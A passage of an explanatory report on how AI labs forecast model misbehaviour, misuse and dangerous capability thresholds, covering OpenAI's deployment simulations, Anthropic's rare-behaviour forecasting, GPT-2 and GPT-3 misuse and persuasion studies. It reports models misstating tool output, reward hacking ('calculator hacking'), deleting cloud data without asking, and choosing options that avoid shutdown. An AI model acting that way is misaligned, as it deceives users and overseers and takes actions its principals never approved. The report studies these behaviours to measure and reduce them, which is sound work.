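| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

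The forecast for lying about tools is the simulation's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the output of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. OpenAI predicted the new rate to within 5%, which it could not have done from the old rate alone.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to do something that scores well in training instead of what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI forecast 17 cases per million replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 352, about 21 times as many. The forecast implied that the behaviour had nearly disappeared since GPT-5.2, but it had become 3.2 times as common, so repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been more accurate.

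To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 again on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This separates two possible sources of error:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ GPT-5.4 on its own conversations) × (GPT-5.4 on its own conversations ÷ actual rate)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, and it would be far from 1 if users had started asking for different things. The second ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, simulated and real, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. Most of the calculator-hacking error came from the second ratio, as did most of the other large errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

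The team suspects that the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, which it says it has since fixed. This is good news for the method, because a lab can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But a manager who relied on the forecast would have wrongly thought that the behaviour had almost gone away.

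The harassment forecasts had a milder version of the same problem. The simulation gave about 37 cases per 100,000 for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56 and 63. Comparing two simulations cancels out a constant bias like this, but it remains when one simulation is used as the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in eight of the eleven disallowed-content categories, and underestimating misbehavior is more dangerous than overestimating it.

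The method had one success, with calculator hacking. When the team later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, its auditor picked out the behaviour, so the same audit would have caught it before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, and the team knew about it before running the test.

Even a perfect simulation would have trouble predicting rates of misbehaviour that keep changing. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also adjusts a model's standing instructions after release, which can change the rates it has forecast. The team concluded that it should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

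### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now publishes these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%) and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation. It reported changes that passed a 10% significance test and didn't correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would pass by chance.

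The simulation seems to have become more realistic. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with real use, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI did not score the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it says it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It says it will prioritise making such a comparison possible in future. A lab that keeps improving its method can easily end up without a track record, because the method has changed by the time each forecast can be checked.

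Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the lab wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original conversation, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time.

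OpenAI used this method to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. The simulation predicted that the model would more often do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. The prediction was a success, though some of the conversations in the simulation came from staff already using a near-final version of the same model.

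OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra got about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for behaviour of this severity or worse. OpenAI treats this as evidence about risk inside the company and warns against using it as a direct measure of how the model will behave for customers, who use it differently.

### How much the private conversations help

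Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the same kind of simulation on about 100,000 of these conversations. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories and compared the results with real rates from ChatGPT. This comes close to measuring directly how much access to private logs improves predictions.

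The public conversations gave better predictions than one might expect from data two to three years old. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.91 in the main study, which covered slightly different models and categories. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at roughly the rate seen in real use.

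Williams and colleagues compared forecasts based on public WildChat conversations with forecasts based on recent private ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data, so the WildChat errors were about 1.4 times as large. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll say the WildChat errors were 1.86 times as large as those from private data. That comparison is less fair because its baseline simulated each model on its own conversations, which no lab has before a release.

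The public data did much worse on six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That seems inconsistent with the average error of only 3.6 that the same article gives for all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six. A few extreme ratios probably explain the 37, since a ratio becomes very large when a sample contains almost no cases. It still makes sense that the public data did worse on these six categories, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and few involved the kind of long task that people now give to agents.

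Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The main study found a rise from 2.5 to 3.1 on a smaller set of models, which could have been chance. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because it's hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

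This was still a test by insiders. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models through the safety software OpenAI uses for real customers. They used OpenAI's list of misbehaviours, which included calculator hacking because OpenAI had already discovered it, and a grader that OpenAI had checked against its own data. The grader had access to the model's tool calls even when the reasoning was hidden. Outsiders would also need access to the unreleased model to forecast a real release. The factor of 1.4 therefore measures only the value of the private conversations, and a real outsider's forecasts would probably be worse than the WildChat forecasts here.

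The "no change" forecast also requires private data. To predict that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts as often as GPT-5.2, a forecaster had to know how often GPT-5.2 did it, and only OpenAI had the logs. OpenAI's most useful advantage in forecasting GPT-5.4's behavior may therefore have been its record of how the previous model had behaved. Its insiders could probably have forecast these rates more accurately than any outsider without running a simulation.

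Outsiders are better placed to compare models that are already public. Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four labs and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Their ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, for the 11 models included in both. Such a ranking can help people choose between models, but it doesn't predict how often any of them will misbehave with real users.

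### Failures too rare to show up in a sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. But labs' most popular models handle billions of messages, so such a failure would happen many times after release.

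Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses once might still succeed once in a thousand tries. They call the chance that a prompt succeeds its elicitation probability. A lab can learn from this probability even when nothing went wrong in a test, because a prompt that almost worked is more worrying than one that wasn't close.

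The method estimates how bad the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that:

−ln Q(n) = A/nᵏ

This formula has the same form as the curve OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems, with the number of prompts in place of computing power. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution. If this holds for −ln(−ln p), where p is a prompt's elicitation probability, then its highest values rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n, which is the formula above in another form. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a small test and extend it to larger n.

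In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 works 0.03% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 1.8% of the time. The value of −ln Q then falls from about 8 to about 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts halves it.

| Number of prompts | −ln Q | How often the worst prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A lab that tested only 1,000 prompts, once each, would probably see no failures. From the curve, it could predict that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces a failure more than a third of the time.

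Many weak prompts can also add up to a large risk. The chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds, if users try each one once, is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of making a model misbehave, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also use the fitted curve to estimate this combined probability.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to make each forecast, then checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000.

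A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some predictions missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of these errors would not matter in practice because both the predicted and actual probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, which was therefore less likely to give a lab false reassurance.

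Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

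They also used multiple-choice questions about invented situations to forecast whether some instructions from a business customer, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, would lead it to choose options that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. The average error in the worst-case probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues showed that they can extrapolate from a small sample to a larger one, which is narrower than predicting a real release. Their "deployments" were larger sets of prompts from the same generator, at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. OpenAI, by contrast, checked its forecasts against what real users did. Real attackers also learn from each other and change their prompts when they find something that works, so the worst prompt after a release may be unlike anything in the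 sample a lab used for its forecast.

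## Feared misuse of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what was observed

OpenAI can now simulate how people will use a new chatbot because it has records of how they used the last one. It had no comparable records in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage for a page or more. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a version about a twelfth of the size.

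### Four claims about one model

The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), contains four separate claims:

1. People would find the text convincing. OpenAI wrote that the samples felt close to human quality, although a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half were reasonable. It thought the public would need to become more sceptical of text online.
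2. People could misuse this model. OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing.
3. Others could replicate it. OpenAI knew that some researchers had the skill to do so. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did at first, and would give the field time to discuss the consequences.
4. Later models would be more dangerous. OpenAI expected that its safety concerns "may grow over time".

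None of these has a date or a probability, so nobody can give them a Brier score. The second is also a conditional warning, since OpenAI introduced its list with "we can also imagine". But the company withheld its best model because of that list, so it evidently thought misuse was likely enough to act on.

### How convincing the text was

In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release. It would publish larger versions of GPT-2 every few months while outside partners studied the ones it still held back. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four sizes, and OpenAI published the ratings with the full model in November.

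| Release, 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version half its size, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing it. In an earlier Cornell study, which OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a propagandist would work. The first claim was therefore correct for text that someone has selected, but the 72% doesn't apply to the model's unselected output.

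Detection software was not a reliable defence either. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and said this was too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector is 95% accurate on both kinds of post. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so 84% of the posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to 9%.

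### Replication took six months

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had published a model as large as the full GPT-2, but two master's students at Brown University published one before the end of the month.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from web pages Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. Replication still took some persistence. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt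 that year, describes solving undocumented problems with Google's chips by trial and error.

OpenAI's third claim was therefore right, but it was the safest of the four. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its previous model and had published a paper about it. The delay OpenAI hoped for lasted about six months.

OpenAI had predicted that others would replicate GPT-2, and withholding the model may have encouraged them to do so. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that he suspects there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

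Falling training costs would eventually have made GPT-2 impossible to contain. Willison (2026) reproduces a note in which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy says he can now train a model that outscores GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original.

### Did withholding the model prevent its misuse?

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could use the model. They trained copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the copies wrote propaganda for each ideology. This confirms that the misuse was possible, which is all OpenAI had strictly claimed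 in its list.

The November finding covers nine months in which OpenAI let most people use only the smaller versions of the model. The warning may therefore have prevented the misuse it described, which is a reason not to count it as a failed forecast.

But the objection applies only to the period when the model was actually unavailable. Anyone could download the Brown students' copy from late August and the original from November. Even before then, the public had a version that readers found almost as credible. If lack of access had been the only thing stopping propagandists and spammers, they should have started using GPT-2 in the following year.

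There is no good count of GPT-2 misuse for that year. People ran the model on their own computers, so OpenAI had no logs of what they wrote with it, and competent spammers would not have disclosed that they used it. The best evidence is Clark's retrospective. He writes that everything on the 2019 list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thinks the effects were less significant than OpenAI had expected, at least up to 2024. Clark helped write the original warning, so he had little reason to play it down.

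So the second claim was probably wrong as a forecast about GPT-2 itself. Withholding the model could have prevented some misuse in the spring and summer of 2019, but it can't explain why there was so little misuse afterward.

Clark's explanation is that OpenAI's staff had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology". Few organisations have OpenAI's skill and money. Most people who want to deceive others need a tool that is easy to use, and in Clark's view the disruptive uses grew once products such as ChatGPT provided one. Knowing the model well didn't improve this part of the forecast and may have made it worse, because OpenAI's staff could easily imagine doing things that most wrongdoers couldn't.

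### Publicity or rehearsal

Some AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". The best tools for detecting a language model's text were language models of the same kind, so Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought withholding GPT-2 held back defensive research more than it held back replication.

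OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Clark himself defended the decision in 2019 by arguing that researchers would one day have to decide what to do with far more powerful systems and would need past cases to learn from, so someone had to create those cases if none existed.

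OpenAI made the rehearsal argument before it could know whether the feared misuse would appear. In its February announcement, it called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised a public review in six months. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Allen Institute and the software company Hugging Face did adopt similar policies.

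The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to test, since a company can be sincerely worried and also enjoy the attention, and it matters little for grading the forecast. The rehearsal argument matters more because it makes the fourth claim more important than the second. A rehearsal can be useful even if the danger never arrives, but the organization running it shouldn't announce that the danger is already here. OpenAI's announcement was hedged enough to be read as a rehearsal, though much of the public took it as a warning of immediate danger.

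### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI had much better evidence about GPT-3 than about GPT-2. It never released GPT-3 for download. Customers used the model through OpenAI's servers from June 2020, so the company could see their requests. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared the company's expectations with the results.

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway public opinion. It wrote its rules and built its detection systems mainly around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes code. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist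 fantasies. OpenAI says it hadn't anticipated some of these uses and hadn't expected others to be so common.

Spam belongs in the second group because it was on the 2019 list. OpenAI anticipated spam but underestimated its share of misuse relative to propaganda, and so prepared mostly for propaganda.

OpenAI also misjudged how much the length of GPT-3's output mattered. It capped the length because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. It later tested longer text in a pilot study and reported that the caps had made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk.

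OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether propaganda was rare or merely less common than spam. The company also reviewed customers' projects and limited how much text they could generate, which may have kept propagandists away. A skilled intelligence agency would also be harder to catch than someone selling fake cures. But OpenAI had designed its detection systems to find political deception. If they kept finding other kinds of misuse instead, the original forecast probably emphasized the wrong kind.

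In this case, OpenAI's privileged access helped only after the release. Before then, the company relied on internal and external research about what bad actors might want, much of which outsiders could also read.

### Propaganda with later models

Covert propagandists now use language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases from a single reporting period, including covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran, and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

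The cases from 2026 closely resemble the 2019 list. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage posts across several platforms. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts originating in Russia that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

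In February 2026 OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused, but that the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI took the status reports as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

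The reports contain much less evidence that AI makes such campaigns succeed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) discusses why some posts drew more engagement than others. AI-written content did not seem to be the decisive factor, and the popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more. In a romance scam, targeted advertising appeared to be a key driver.

These reports include only the misuse that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, so they can establish that a kind of misuse exists but not how common it is. The most skilful operators are the least likely to appear in them.

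Evidence from outside the labs suggests that text was not the most important medium for disinformation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 entries in a dataset of AI-generated disinformation. In 58 (52%), the content misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or believed, most often through fake video or audio. OpenAI had mentioned synthetic video and audio in 2019, but as an existing problem that GPT-2 would add to.

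Clark believes that the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024 was filling the web with low-grade material, mostly to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI, which had been looking for malicious users, hadn't listed this use.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

If the fourth claim is about what models can do, experiments now strongly support it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

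*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. AI models and humans held text conversations about policy with members of the British public. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. The AI models moved views by 4.6 points more than the humans did.

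The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters given extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which is roughly what OpenAI had feared in 2019 about text that is easy to produce.

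AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had worn off. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

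The participants had also agreed to a conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with someone who was trying to change their mind, which few people do in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic situation by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

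Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. One point could still decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction. But that would require control of the chatbot, a different threat from the spammers and forgers OpenAI had in mind in 2019.

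Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This argument is weaker than the experiment because successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, but both support the same conclusion. Leaving aside biological and cyber risks, which labs forecast separately, OpenAI was right in 2019 that later models would be better at deception and persuasion and that more people would abuse them. So far, the evidence doesn't show that this abuse has done political damage on the scale OpenAI's warning suggested.

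## Forecasts that models would reach dangerous capability levels

Labs make more formal forecasts about the dangers they consider worst, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks. They forecast when a model will reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards.

### From a danger to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For each danger, OpenAI works out how someone could use AI to cause it, and then what abilities the model would need. In biology, a model is at the "High" level if it can help people with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. The level above, "Critical", is for dangers without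 precedent. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one.

OpenAI can't test the biological threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Instead, it tests models on related knowledge and skills, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. A committee of company leaders weighs the scores with other evidence and advises OpenAI's top management, which makes the decision.

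In May 2025 Anthropic had a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Its policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model at that level. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

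Labs can also move or remove their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) reserved the Critical level in cybersecurity for models that could attack flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold that is easier to reach. The 2023 version also set levels for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped them in April 2025 because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

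### What the policies say about forecasting

Some safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model, take a long time to build, so a lab that waits for a model to fail a test may not have them ready. For this reason, OpenAI's 2023 policy assigned one team to forecast changes in risk and report monthly to the company's leaders and board. The policy's restrictions applied if a model had reached a dangerous capability level or if OpenAI forecast that it would.

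In the policy's worked example, the team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its estimates, and projects that cyber risk will be Critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The company then stops developing that model until it has enough safeguards. The 2025 version contains much less about forecasting. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and says forecasts may lead it to test a model during development.

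Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a safety margin: tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from dangerous capabilities. This requires forecasting what a model at six times the scale could do. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It said its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

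Under the looser requirement in the 2025 policy, Anthropic would run full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements. It would then judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques.

One of Anthropic's current thresholds depends on a forecast. Under the April 2026 policy, Anthropic will consider AI research dangerously automated if, among other possibilities, it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In the policy's example, if effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one. But once AI does much of the research, Anthropic can't observe the normal rate and will have to estimate it.

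METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has proposed the most quantitative approach. Under its template safety policy, a company would fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, producing a number that outsiders could later check. The forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI have published are much less precise.

### The 2023 Senate forecast

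In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help many more people attempt large-scale biological attacks within two to three years if developers didn't put safeguards in place. The deadline for that forecast fell between July 2025 and July 2026.

In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. Earlier that month, Anthropic had still stated in its policy that the lower ASL-2 standard was appropriate for all its models. It activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, although it had not established this.

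Judged by Anthropic's decision to take precautions, Amodei's forecast was right to within a couple of months and slightly too cautious. That is impressive, since the best public model when he made it was GPT-4. But he was forecasting what attackers could do, and his company's decision doesn't establish that. The absence of a large attack doesn't establish it either, because he was warning about a world without safeguards.

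Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections since then and found other thresholds harder to judge. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely.

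### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI's advance warnings came much closer to the event.

| Level | Warning | First model OpenAI placed at the level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| High, cybersecurity | November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | under 3 months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

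OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that the company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High capability level in biology. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which Fortune (2025) reported was the company's first product with that rating. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5 and to later models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

This forecast was correct but not very difficult. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous biological abilities during training, so by 18 June it had probably seen results from the model it was about to release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes its previous models as "on the cusp" of High, so only a small improvement was needed to reach that level.

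OpenAI first gave the cybersecurity warning in a November 2025 model report, which rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, below High but said OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. This was more a planning rule than a forecast, since it would have been sensible even if most new models fell short. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* rated one of those models, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the threshold. OpenAI gave its first High cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

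Outsiders could have made a similar forecast from OpenAI's test results. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a High rating soon. They couldn't have known exactly what score would lead to that rating, though, because it also depends on OpenAI's judgement.

The warning about Critical was hardly a forecast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had tested an upcoming model, Astra, over the past few days and had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and said that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development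 and release to strengthen safeguards. *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

In its 2023 policy, OpenAI had imagined six months' notice of a Critical model, but the public got 27 days between the first warning and the release. OpenAI may have had an earlier private forecast, but its August announcement mentions only recent tests and expert assessments. OpenAI disclosed the result within a day, which is good for the public but doesn't show that the company predicted it.

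None of these warnings included a probability, and all of them came when OpenAI already had reason to think a model was near the threshold. A fairer record would include forecasts that a level was still a year or more away, since models could have reached it sooner.

### A rating is not a measurement

A forecast that a model will be rated High can come true without the model having the dangerous ability. The lab defines the level, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it can give the rating as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has the same caveat about cybersecurity, and explains that the company "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,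 as saying without that caveat that it was the first model that "hits" High.

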